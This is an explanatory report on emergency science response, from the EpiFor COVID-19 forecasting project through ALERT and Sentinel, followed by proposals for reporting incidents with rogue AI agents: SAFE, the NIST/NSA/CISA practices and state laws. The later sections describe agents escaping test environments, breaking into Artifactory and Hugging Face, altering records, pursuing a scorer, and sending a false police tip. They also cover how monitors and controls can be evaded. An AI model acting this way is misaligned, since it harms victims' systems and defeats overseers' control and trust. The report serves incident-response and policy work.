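In early 2020, a group that included several AI safety researchers set out to help governments respond to COVID-19 through a project called Epidemic Forecasting, or EpiFor. The group was made up largely of outsiders to epidemiology, whereas the people who fought the Morris worm and repaired Log4j already knew the software they were working on. EpiFor's founder, Jan Kulveit, had trained as a physicist and was studying AI alignment at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford University research group that has since closed. He left alignment work for a full year. Much of what is known about the project comes from his own account, *What we tried* (2022), and from related posts he wrote with his collaborator Gavin Leech. Confidentiality agreements limit what he can say about the governments he advised.

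Kulveit worked on COVID-19 partly to test his ideas. Alignment researchers may wait years to find out whether their work helped, and they rely on theories about how governments and universities will fail in a crisis. In a pandemic, he could see within weeks whether such theories were right.

### How Epidemic Forecasting began

Kulveit expected epidemic modellers to fail decision-makers in several ways. They would advise prestigious clients in rich countries and leave most of the world without forecasts. They would keep their raw results private, and use the number of confirmed cases where they needed the number of infections. Many would also publish a single prediction, although ministers need to know what would happen under each available policy. He spent about two weeks trying to persuade better-placed people to act, then started the project himself.

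He recruited colleagues from FHI and friends from the Czech branch of effective altruism, a movement whose members look for the most effective ways to do good. Personal contacts mattered as much as they had in the response to the Morris worm. Leech and Kulveit (2022) write in *Case for emergency response teams* that EpiFor was only effective because its core members already knew each other.

The team first built a website that estimated the current number of infections in most countries and showed what might happen with no restrictions, a mild response or a strong one. Skilled forecasters estimated the real number of infections in a few countries, and the team used simple mathematical models to extend these estimates to the rest. It then fed the results into a large epidemic model to project each scenario. Kulveit claims that for a time the site had the world's best estimates of actual infections,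 which often differed from confirmed cases by a factor of ten or a hundred. He does not compare the site's estimates with others in detail. Gaps of that size between infections and confirmed cases are plausible, since most countries were testing few people at the time.

The site became popular in some countries, but not in English-speaking ones, and the team soon had more requests for help than it could handle, so it gave priority to the largest clients. It advised several state-level governments in Pakistan and joined a modelling consortium of Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency. It turned away the health ministry of another country with more than 100 million people. These requests are good evidence that governments wanted such forecasts, but weaker evidence that the forecasts changed anything, because Kulveit does not describe a decision in Pakistan or Africa that depended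 on them.

EpiFor also advised a large vaccine manufacturer. A vaccine trial produces a result only after enough participants have caught the disease, so companies want to run trials where infections will be high. They must choose those places months ahead. So many places had severe outbreaks that good forecasts made little difference, but Kulveit still thinks the work was an excellent bet at the time.

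He also advised the Czech government, mostly outside the project. He helped design a system that automatically adjusted the country's restrictions according to risk, and helped run a scientific advisory group from March to June 2021.

### Which restrictions reduced transmission?

Governments imposed many restrictions within a few weeks of each other in the spring of 2020, and it was hard to tell which worked. EpiFor and dozens of volunteers compiled a database of these measures. A team at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, five minutes' walk from FHI, was doing the same, and neither released its data much before the other. The Blavatnik team had about 100 volunteers, so EpiFor gave up its own database. Kulveit later had doubts about this decision, because the design of the Blavatnik database made it difficult to estimate the effects of individual measures.

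EpiFor kept working on its statistical model. On 30 March, Imperial College London published an influential analysis of 11 European countries, which found that the restrictions had greatly reduced transmission. The analysis could not separate the effects of individual measures because it covered so few countries. It used "lockdown" for all the restrictions together, and Kulveit thinks this may have encouraged people to see the choice as lockdown or nothing.

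Jan Brauner, Sören Mindermann, Mrinank Sharma and 16 co-authors, with Kulveit listed last, built on the Imperial model and used more data. They released a preprint in late May, and *Science* published the final version, *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, in December 2020. The team recorded when 41 countries, 34 of them in Europe, introduced each measure between January and the end of May. Two people entered the data independently to catch mistakes. The team then combined the dates with national counts of confirmed cases and deaths.

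People test positive or die some time after they are infected. The model uses estimates of these delays to work out when infections probably happened and how fast they were growing. It expresses this growth through the reproduction number R, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Every country starts with its own value, R₀, and each measure in force multiplies it by a further factor:

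R = R₀ × e^(−α₁x₁) × e^(−α₂x₂) × …

Here x₁ is 1 on days when the first measure is in force and 0 on other days, and α₁ is the strength of its effect, which may differ somewhat between countries. The team could separate the measures because countries introduced them on different dates and in different combinations. The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of plausible strengths and gives more weight to those that fit the data. It produced these estimates:

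| Measure | Reduction in R | 95 per cent credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gatherings limited to 1,000 people | 23% | 0 to 40% |
| Gatherings limited to 100 people | 34% | 12 to 52% |
| Gatherings limited to 10 people | 42% | 17 to 60% |
| Some high-risk businesses closed | 18% | −8 to 40% |
| Most nonessential face-to-face businesses closed | 27% | −3 to 49% |
| Schools and universities closed | 38% | 16 to 54% |
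| Stay-at-home order on top of the other measures | 13% | −5 to 31% |

The effects multiply. Suppose R starts at 3 in a country that closes its schools and universities and limits gatherings to ten people. On the central estimates, R falls to 3 × 0.62 × 0.58, or about 1.08, and the epidemic still grows slowly. If the country also closes most nonessential businesses, R falls to about 0.79 and the epidemic shrinks. So a government might be able to control the virus without ordering people to stay at home.

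The figure for stay-at-home orders measures the extra effect of the order in countries that had usually closed schools and businesses already, so it does not mean that lockdowns as a whole achieved little. Multiplying the central estimates for the strictest version of every measure gives a reduction in R of about 77 per cent.

The intervals are wide, and for three of the seven measures they extend below zero, so the data are compatible with those measures having no effect. Brauner and colleagues repeated the analysis under 206 alternative conditions. They changed the assumed delays, left out countries, altered the model's structure, and removed measures from the data to see how much an unrecorded influence could distort the results. They also checked whether the model could predict the epidemic in countries it had not been fitted to. The exact percentages changed, but the estimated effects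 generally remained large for closing educational institutions and banning all but the smallest gatherings, and small for adding a stay-at-home order.

Even with these checks, the study was still observational. People frightened by the news may have started staying at home before their government acted, and the model could attribute some of that change to the next measure introduced. Closing schools may have worked partly by keeping parents at home or convincing them that the danger was serious. Most countries also closed schools and universities at nearly the same time, so the study could not show which closure mattered more.

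Vincent Chin, John Ioannidis and colleagues (2021) criticised the Imperial team's models, which belong to the same family as EpiFor's. When they compared Imperial models on European data, lockdown was by far the most effective measure in one but had little or no effect in another, which accounted for how much people were moving around. EpiFor's 206 checks make it less likely that its findings depend on one arbitrary assumption, but they cannot exclude an error shared by all versions of its model.

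The estimates in *Science* may also apply only to the spring of 2020. A later study of Europe's second wave, by many of the same researchers, found that closing schools had a smaller effect, possibly because schools had introduced safety measures by then.

Kulveit reports that civil servants in several governments used the paper, and that it became one of the ten most discussed in the journal's history by Altmetric's count of online mentions. The journal published it too late for the decisions of the first wave, but the preprint had by then been available for more than six months.

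### What held the project back?

Kulveit believes EpiFor missed its best opportunity in the summer of 2020. It had estimates of how restrictions and the seasons affected transmission, and forecasters who could predict when governments would act. The team wanted to combine the estimates and forecasts in a website that would warn Western countries of new waves about three months ahead. An early donor, Tim Telleen-Lawton, had paid for much of the work until then, and Kulveit thinks another $100,000 to $500,000 would have been enough.

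A large foundation outside effective altruism was willing to pay $100,000, but the team could not find a way to receive it. Oxford could not accept the money on terms that would have let the team hire forecasters in time. The team then tried to receive it through a charity, but the funder could only support charities it had vetted, and considered vetting too slow and costly for such a small grant. No effective altruist funder provided the money instead. Kulveit acknowledges an obvious conflict of interest in complaining about this. Nobody can know how accurate the forecasts would have been, since predicting an epidemic three months ahead means predicting how people and governments will behave.

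Academic review probably made the *Science* paper more reliable by demanding more checks, but it also led the team to cut material that governments needed. Reviewers distrusted numbers that came from forecasters' judgement. The first preprint also included a survey asking people how much they would dislike various restrictions, such as two weeks without bars or two months of compulsory masks. Governments could have used the answers to compare a measure's effectiveness with how much people would dislike it. The team had trouble getting this part published and eventually removed it. They could have kept the survey by choosing a less prestigious journal, but they expected far fewer people to read the paper there.

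The shortage Leech and Kulveit mention most prominently is of project managers, especially ones who also understood research. The members had also never trained together, and had to sort out differences in management style and commitment during the emergency. EpiFor has since ended.

### Was this typical of emergency science?

EpiFor's history describes in detail how one group formed and where it got stuck, but one founder's recollections cannot show how common such groups were. In *Consolidation in a crisis* (2020), Caroline Fry, Xiaojing Cai, Yi Zhang and Caroline Wagner compared coronavirus papers from the first months of the pandemic with those published before it. The newer papers had smaller teams and involved fewer countries, and researchers in developing countries were largely absent. The share of papers written jointly by Chinese and American researchers rose from 3.6 to 4.9 per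 cent.

A likely explanation for this is that people who need to work quickly choose partners they already know and trust, as Kulveit did. Author counts cannot confirm this because they do not show why a team formed, and they do not measure the quality of its work. An early count also favours small teams if they publish faster, since larger collaborations may still be writing. Author counts also miss work that never becomes a paper, such as EpiFor's advice to governments in Pakistan.

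The economist Tyler Cowen, the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu started Fast Grants in April 2020 because they thought ordinary science funding was too slow for a pandemic. Scientists could complete the application in less than half an hour. The first successful applicants had an answer within 48 hours. Later ones, whose proposals often needed closer examination, had one within two weeks. By the middle of 2021 the fund had awarded more than $50 million to about 260 projects.

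The founders then surveyed the recipients. Sixty-four per cent of those who answered said their work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32 per cent said the grant had sped it up by a few months. These figures suggest that fast funding was scarce even for established scientists. But recipients have reason to praise their funder, and may not know what they would have done without the grant. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a grant would be more convincing, because it would show how many found money elsewhere.

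EpiFor had found a willing donor but had no organisation that could take the money and spend it in time, so a quick funding decision would have solved only part of its problem. Any improvised group faces this risk, including those that now hope for rapid AI safety grants.

### ALERT

In April 2022, Leech and Kulveit proposed a permanent reserve, the Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team, or ALERT. (Longtermists give great weight to the effects of their actions on the distant future.) Its 30 to 50 reservists would keep their ordinary jobs and promise to be at least 90 per cent likely to switch to emergency work at two days' notice. Leech and Kulveit rejected a full-time team because the best people would not want to sit idle between emergencies. They thought PhD students would be especially suitable, since a student with an agreeable supervisor can change projects quickly, often without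 new funding.

Most of ALERT's design addresses problems EpiFor had faced. ALERT would have a dormant, legally registered organisation with money in its account, so that it could hire people at once. It would have more managers than it normally needed. The reservists would practise together for one or two weeks a year, on an invented crisis or a small real one. Somebody would watch the news and call them up when a risk passed a set threshold.

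By October 2022, ALERT had seed funding, a board and 50 candidate reservists, and was close to hiring a director, but the project then faded. In late 2023, the forecaster Nuño Sempere posted a proposal on the crowdfunding site Manifund to revive the idea. In the proposal, *ALERT*, he wrote that several people had taken up the project in turn and each had given up because of "the vicissitudes of life". There appears to be no public record of ALERT ever calling up its reservists.

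The proposal was also vague about AI. It called for reservists who understood machine learning, but its examples of suitable emergencies were a pandemic and a massive solar storm. One commenter asked what such an organisation would do in an AI emergency, and later concluded that nobody had a good answer.

### Sentinel

Sempere's version became Sentinel. He and Vidur Kapur, one of Sentinel's forecasters, had both contributed to EpiFor, and Leech joined Sentinel as a reservist. *Sentinel Funding Memo* (Sempere and Sur, 2024) describes two connected teams, one to watch for signs of a global catastrophe and estimate how likely it was, and the other to act on the warnings.

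By the autumn of 2024 the forecasting team had four members, who used language models to sort through about two million news items a week and published a weekly report. The response team had about ten members. On its web page *Emergency response team*, Sentinel said it wanted "capable strays", people who had no conventional job and could switch quickly to something new. The response team had a trial run when Iran attacked Israel, though Sempere does not explain what it did. He admitted in an update on Manifund that he was much more confident of detecting a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in advance than of being able to do anything about it.

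Some early sceptics had suggested that Sentinel should only forecast and leave the response to others. Sempere and Sur replied that a team working beside the forecasters could start sooner, and that small groups sometimes do better than governments. Their main example was VaccinateCA, a group of volunteers in California who phoned pharmacies during the pandemic to ask which had vaccine doses, then published the answers. This is a good argument for emergencies in which anyone can collect the information, but it applies less well to an AI incident, because volunteers cannot collect a company's transcripts in the same way.

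Sur and Sempere (2025) reported in *Sentinel* in November that they had raised $700,000 of a budget of about $1.6 million. None of it was for emergency response, which Sentinel had cut back that year for lack of money. The founders had also decided that a fixed reserve team was too limited, and now wanted to build a large list of volunteers, recording what each could do. With a further $295,000, they hoped to hire a head of emergency response for a year, hold three drills, and keep a $100,000 fund that they could spend within 24 hours.

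Sentinel was still publishing weekly forecasts in April 2026. In the 20 April issue of *Sentinel Global Risks Watch* (Sempere, 2026), its forecasters put the chance of a cyberattack causing more than $15 billion in damage within a year at 14 per cent, with individual estimates from 5 to 25 per cent. They were responding partly to the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. In the newsletter, Sentinel still describes itself as both a foresight team and an emergency response team, although the emergency response work had received little money.

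Neither ALERT nor Sentinel is named as a participant in the main accounts of the Hugging Face and myNetwork incidents. Members may have helped privately, but there is no public sign that anyone called on a reserve team. EpiFor has a looser link to the Hugging Face response through Oliver Habryka, whom Kulveit lists as a contributor to EpiFor. Habryka later ran Lightcone Infrastructure, some of whose staff helped decode the traces of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026.

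## What has been built or proposed so that the next response starts sooner?

A reserve team like Sentinel's cannot respond to an incident until the team hears about it, which often takes months. Manifold Security, an AI security start-up, keeps a ledger of incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. By 30 October 2026, the ledger contained 59 publicly reported cases from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026).

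Most disclosures also left out details that outside researchers would need. Only 12 per cent gave the exact model and version, and 24 per cent fully explained the root cause. Companies had not fully revealed 92 per cent of what Manifold calls the core details of an agent's set-up, such as its model, standing instructions and reasoning settings. Anyone who wants to reproduce an incident without these details has to guess, as Wang and colleagues often did when they built their simulations.

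Manifold sells products for detecting and responding to problems with AI agents (SiliconANGLE, *Manifest platform from Manifold targets AI agent supply chain security gaps*, 2026), so it has a commercial interest in these findings. It compiled the ledger from public reports, so undisclosed incidents are missing and the true delay may be longer.

The 70 days also include both the time a company takes to notice an incident and the time it then takes to tell anyone. In the TechRadar opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga mentions a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Nobody detected it for 72 days, so a deadline for reporting known incidents would not have helped. The article also says that OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia that its agents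 had breached a government Medicare portal. A deadline might have shortened that delay. OpenAI has since apologised for it, according to a weekly digest from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI, 2026).

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The most detailed industry proposal for faster reporting is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, the group Nvidia launched after the Hugging Face intrusion, published a draft for comment on 4 August. The alliance was then one week old (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face worked on the draft (Linux Foundation, *Proposing the SAFE Working Group*, 2026).

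SAFE would be open to AI developers, companies that use their models, cloud and tool providers, operators of critical infrastructure and independent researchers. Members would have to report an incident if an AI system entered someone else's system without permission or breached confidential information, or if an agent kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it had no authorisation. They would also have to report some near misses, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

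If a member's agent broke into another company's server, the member would tell that company as soon as possible and submit a confidential report to SAFE within four business days. Customers whose data might be exposed would have to be told within 72 hours, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The member would publish a preliminary account within 30 days, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevented it, and an update on repairs within 90 days. It would also have to keep the agent's instructions and transcript, and a record of the credentials the agent had used.

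SAFE would then compare the incident with others, looking at the model, its safeguards and tools, the monitoring, and the people in charge. If the same weakness recurred, SAFE could publish recommended controls, tests or rules for detecting similar behaviour.

Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A member would have to report an attack even if its agent believed the target was part of a simulation. The rule is sensible because investigators may need weeks to work out what an agent believed, and the victim needs to secure its systems long before that.

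*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who argues that coordinated vulnerability disclosure does not suit agents because there may be no patch to issue when a model misbehaves. He expects reports of near misses to be the most useful, since nobody publishes an account of an agent that tested a barrier and failed to get past it. Other companies running similar agents could use these reports before one of their own agents succeeds.

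SAFE may not be operating yet. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments. There seems to be no public sign that it has handled an incident since then.

### Is SAFE like NASA's reporting system?

Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that SAFE is modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots and others in aviation report mistakes and dangerous situations in confidence. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, a short newsletter item, says the system has received more than a million reports and attributes this success to three conditions. NASA holds the reports, while the Federal Aviation Administration enforces the rules. People who send a qualifying report are protected from penalties. NASA also removes their identities before adding a report to its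 database.

SAFE does not yet meet the first two conditions. The draft recommends neutral governance, with no single company in control and government agencies only as observers, but no independent body has taken charge of the data. SAFE also offers no immunity. The draft states that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", so a company that preserved its agent's transcript for SAFE might have to hand it to a victim's lawyers.

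The third condition would be hard to meet even with good rules, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Thousands of pilots could have written a given anonymous report, but anyone who read about hundreds of agents attacking an AI hosting company would have guessed that the report came from one of a few developers.

Julien Soriano, who helps lead security at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that people wanted to share. The alliance hopes that the security industry's habit of sharing threat information will make up for the missing legal protection. But companies usually share information about attacks by others, while SAFE would require them to report harm done by their own agents, for which a victim might sue them.

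Boitano also compared an agent's records to an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison mixes up two parts of aviation safety, because NASA's confidential system relies on people's own accounts, while accident investigators examine flight recorders. SAFE would need to persuade companies to be as frank as pilots are with NASA and to supply the evidence that accident investigators can demand.

### Who is in the alliance?

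The alliance has more than 120 members, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Tech.eu reports that they include Microsoft, Dell, Adobe and the French AI developer Mistral, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. The absence of those four is a serious weakness because, by TechRadar's count, they disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents in training or testing between July and October. The alliance grew out of an open letter in support of open models, which OpenAI and Google did sign.

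Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said the company wanted to "get ahead of the conversation" about new AI laws in the White House and Congress. At a conference in Prague, someone asked him whether the alliance was only a symbolic gesture by companies that would not share information with rivals. Weatherford replied that its success depended on the people taking part, and pointed to its many members. He admitted that companies would always ask whether sharing was in their interest.

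Asked why OpenAI was absent, he said that hundreds of companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation, which now runs the alliance, to vet them. He did not say whether OpenAI was one of them. The number of members is also weak evidence of commitment, since joining is much easier for a company than reporting its own agent. The charge that the alliance is symbolic will be easier to judge once a member has reported its own agent.

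### Ten practices from the American government

On 16 October, the American agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The document's title uses "super intelligence" because President Trump had ordered the executive branch to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence".

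The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's policies or security measures. The policies can be implicit, so AISI's agents could fall under the definition even though the institute had never told them to avoid social engineering. If an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, however, the agencies consider the action instructed and exclude it. TechRadar's article objects to this exclusion. The objection is reasonable from a victim's point of view, since the damage is the same, but investigators need the distinction because the two problems have different remedies.

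The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They include several measures that would have been useful in July, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*:

- Operators should expect agents to find flaws, and let them reach only approved network addresses through a monitored gateway.
- When an agent breaks out, they should shut it down automatically, pause similar agents and check those for the same behaviour.
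- They should keep logs that agents cannot alter, with the time of each action, and check an AI analyst's findings with humans and with models from another family.
- Before restarting, they should verify that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it.
- They should notify everyone whose systems the agent exploited, including those that were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders.

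The agencies also recommend "training-safe" recovery, which means correcting an incident that happens during training without reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect. For example, punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it might teach the model to avoid the monitor.

Under the voluntary incident practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA, only senior leaders should decide to start or resume a risky run. Organisations should also work with independent auditors, share near misses with NIST and the NSA, and tell the public what they can as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Members of an industry and research group that NIST convenes commented on the practices before publication, ExecutiveGov notes.

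TechRadar's article criticises the agencies for writing mainly for AI developers and leaving victims without guidance. This is partly fair, because the practices include little that would help a company in Hugging Face's position protect its own logs or recognise an intruding agent. But victims would still benefit if developers followed the advice on notification and transcripts.

Legal fears may limit how much companies share. Frances Green, the lawyer who wrote the National Law Review article, expects the voluntary practices to become a standard for judging whether a company acted reasonably. She also advises companies to have a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, to keep the results confidential in court. A company that takes this advice may be slower to give a victim its transcripts.

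### What NIST learned from its workshop

The practices followed a NIST workshop on 14 May, where more than 400 people discussed how to manage AI incidents. NIST published its report in November. Participants had identified several difficulties that investigators later ran into that summer. Ordinary security monitoring may miss changes in a model's behaviour, according to ExecutiveGov, and isolating one machine may not stop an agent that has access to many services. Investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because the model responds differently the next time.

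Participants also recommended settling access to evidence in contracts. A company that uses an agent may depend on a model provider, a cloud company and a reseller for the records it needs. If the contracts already require these suppliers to preserve evidence and give notice, the company does not have to negotiate during an emergency. Such terms would not help a maintainer like the one at myNetwork, who had no contract with the operator of the agent that targeted the project.

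NIST plans to revise its standard guide to incident response. One part would cover cyberattacks involving AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST also wants to create a standing community of people who manage AI incidents, with workshops and practice exercises. This may be the most useful part of the plan for rapid collaborations, because regular exercises would let more people meet before an incident. The defenders against Conficker and the founders of EpiFor relied on people they already knew.

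### What developers share with each other and with outsiders

Leading AI developers already exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Its slides for NIST's workshop list three subjects: weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The list does not separately mention harm that an agent causes on its own initiative, although such an incident could reveal a weakness or a worrying capability. The forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. It warns governments not to design sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties, because companies might then share less.

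The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes a new system for outside researchers to report flaws. The system's builders found that even experienced researchers often do not know where to send a report, and that telling one developer does not inform the others.

Outside evaluators who work permanently inside a company could learn about an incident without waiting for a report. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to host such evaluators, though METR's work since then on Anthropic's incidents has been retrospective. An evaluator at OpenAI in early July could have questioned the decision to resume testing after agents took over Artifactory, but only with access to security alerts as well as models. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish may also be unable to warn victims.

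Other plans would rely less on a single company's promise. In late September, leading AI companies and President Trump signed an accord on internal controls and external audits. ASPI reports that the accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Congressman Ro Khanna plans a bill that would require AI laboratories to have independent auditors on site. Giving auditors a legal right to stay would ease the pressure that METR acknowledged when it wrote about OpenAI.

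### What the law requires

OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the Hugging Face intrusion, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers of advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", and all three laws use the same four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

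The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside the companies knew whether the agents had concealed anything. The later findings about the scorer and the altered records strengthen the case for deception. It is still debatable whether an attack with limited financial damage and no injuries showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

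Arnold and Llerena object that a company may have to finish its investigation before it knows whether it must report anything. They would base the duty to report on how much the government or the public could learn from an event. Unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures would be good candidates, even if nobody was harmed. They also want the law to cover models that developers use internally, because these may be more capable than public ones and have fewer safeguards.

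The reports must also be detailed enough to be useful. Existing laws require little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena want them to cover how well the test environment was secured, what instructions the agents had, how quickly the company detected the problem and told the victims, and whether there had been earlier warnings. Officials would need the power to ask further questions and to pass the answers to agencies with the right expertise. Some state laws currently restrict such sharing, and a company's work on a report does little for public safety if the report stays with a small state agency.

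The Australian government wants a law requiring AI companies to report incidents involving rogue agents to both the affected organisation and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. It hopes to introduce the legislation before the end of 2026, according to ASPI, which cites ABC News. OpenAI has promised an Australian taskforce that will recommend improvements to incident reporting.

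### Applying the rules to the Hugging Face incident

None of these rules existed in July 2026. The table shows what might have happened if OpenAI and Hugging Face had belonged to SAFE and OpenAI had followed the ten practices. This assumes that SAFE's deadlines run from the moment a company discovers an incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | With SAFE | With the ten practices |
|---|---|---|---|
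| 27 June | OpenAI let a test run continue after an alert | No clear duty to report | OpenAI might have stopped the agents involved and checked others |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI found that agents controlled Artifactory, fixed the flaw and resumed testing | A confidential report by 9 July, if this counted as a near miss | OpenAI would have tested its new controls before restarting |
| 8–13 July | Agents got out and attacked Hugging Face | No change, because OpenAI did not know | A monitored gateway or planted decoys might have revealed the escape |
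| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer | A possible match between the two companies' reports | No direct help for Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI stopped the tests and identified the victim | No change, because it told Hugging Face the same day | Automatic shutdown could have saved about five and a half hours |
| 21–27 July | The companies published their first accounts | No change, because both met the 30-day limit | Hugging Face could have received the agents' transcripts |

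The practices could have made the biggest difference between 5 and 8 July, around the time OpenAI resumed testing. A replay of the Artifactory break-in might not have revealed a new route, but a strict gateway would have been a second barrier. OpenAI's leaders would also have had to explicitly accept the remaining risk. If they had delayed the restart, the July intrusion at Hugging Face might not have happened.

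SAFE would have been much less helpful at this stage. A report filed on 9 July would have reached the exchange two days before the break-in, but nobody yet knew that Hugging Face was a target. By 17 July, an analyst with reports from both companies might have connected them through the name of OpenAI's server, if Hugging Face had noticed the name by then. The attack was over, but OpenAI was still running the tests.

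After OpenAI identified the victim, the delays came from decoding evidence and working out why the agents had acted as they did, not from notification. The public didn't learn about the agents' interest in the scorer until 26 August. If Hugging Face had received complete transcripts in July, its engineers could have looked for this motive before publishing their timeline. Reliable times for each action would also have spared the outside investigators a lot of estimation. They would still have needed days or weeks to analyse the transcripts, and OpenAI's permission to study the model's training.

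Several delays would have remained. The agents had probed Hugging Face by 13 May, but a duty to notify the company would have had no effect until someone at OpenAI recognised what had happened. Neither SAFE nor the ten practices appears to remedy the guardrail lockout that forced Hugging Face to change models. A developer could also meet a 90-day deadline for describing repairs without having found the root cause, which METR wants independent researchers to investigate.

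### Should companies have to report?

Voluntary, confidential reporting works best for near misses. Usually only the operator knows that an agent tested a barrier and failed, so a government would have trouble enforcing a duty to report it. A company that fears punishment can also look less carefully for such events. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that a company has a reason to do less risk assessment if it has to report only what an assessment finds and no law sets how thorough the assessment must be.

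The Cyber Safety Review Board's Log4j inquiry partly supports the voluntary approach, because American companies cooperated with a body that could not punish them. But the Board could do nothing when a Chinese company did not answer. Voluntary schemes collect evidence from willing companies, which then face more scrutiny than rivals that stay silent. The main AI developers have not joined SAFE.

The case for a legal duty is much stronger when an agent has entered someone else's system. The victim may need to replace stolen credentials or remove malicious code, and should not have to depend on the operator's goodwill. Enforcement is also easier because these incidents leave traces that outsiders can find, so a company that hid one would risk exposure. Volunteers, for example, discovered the agents' posts on the German wiki.

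One objection is that a company dealing with an emergency has no time to write a careful report. The Frontier Model Forum warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis, and Hal Lonas, the technology chief of the identity-checking company Trulioo, told IT Brew that companies need some time to fix their weaknesses, though he thinks 70 days is far too long. Arnold and Llerena would require only a simple notice at first if a full report would interfere with containment, and more detail later. The first notice can be as simple as OpenAI's request on 20 July that Hugging Face revoke certain credentials.

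Lawmakers could combine the two approaches by requiring companies to notify victims and protecting companies that report near misses in confidence. They would also need somebody to investigate serious cases. In September, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member federal board to do this, according to ExecutiveGov. The board would not be a regulator, so it might win companies' cooperation as the earlier Board did, but it would need a way to obtain transcripts from companies that refused.

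Australia's plan comes closest to a general duty to notify victims. Its effect would depend on how the law defines an affected organisation and whether it can be applied to foreign companies. Even a broad Australian law might not help the administrator of the German wiki.
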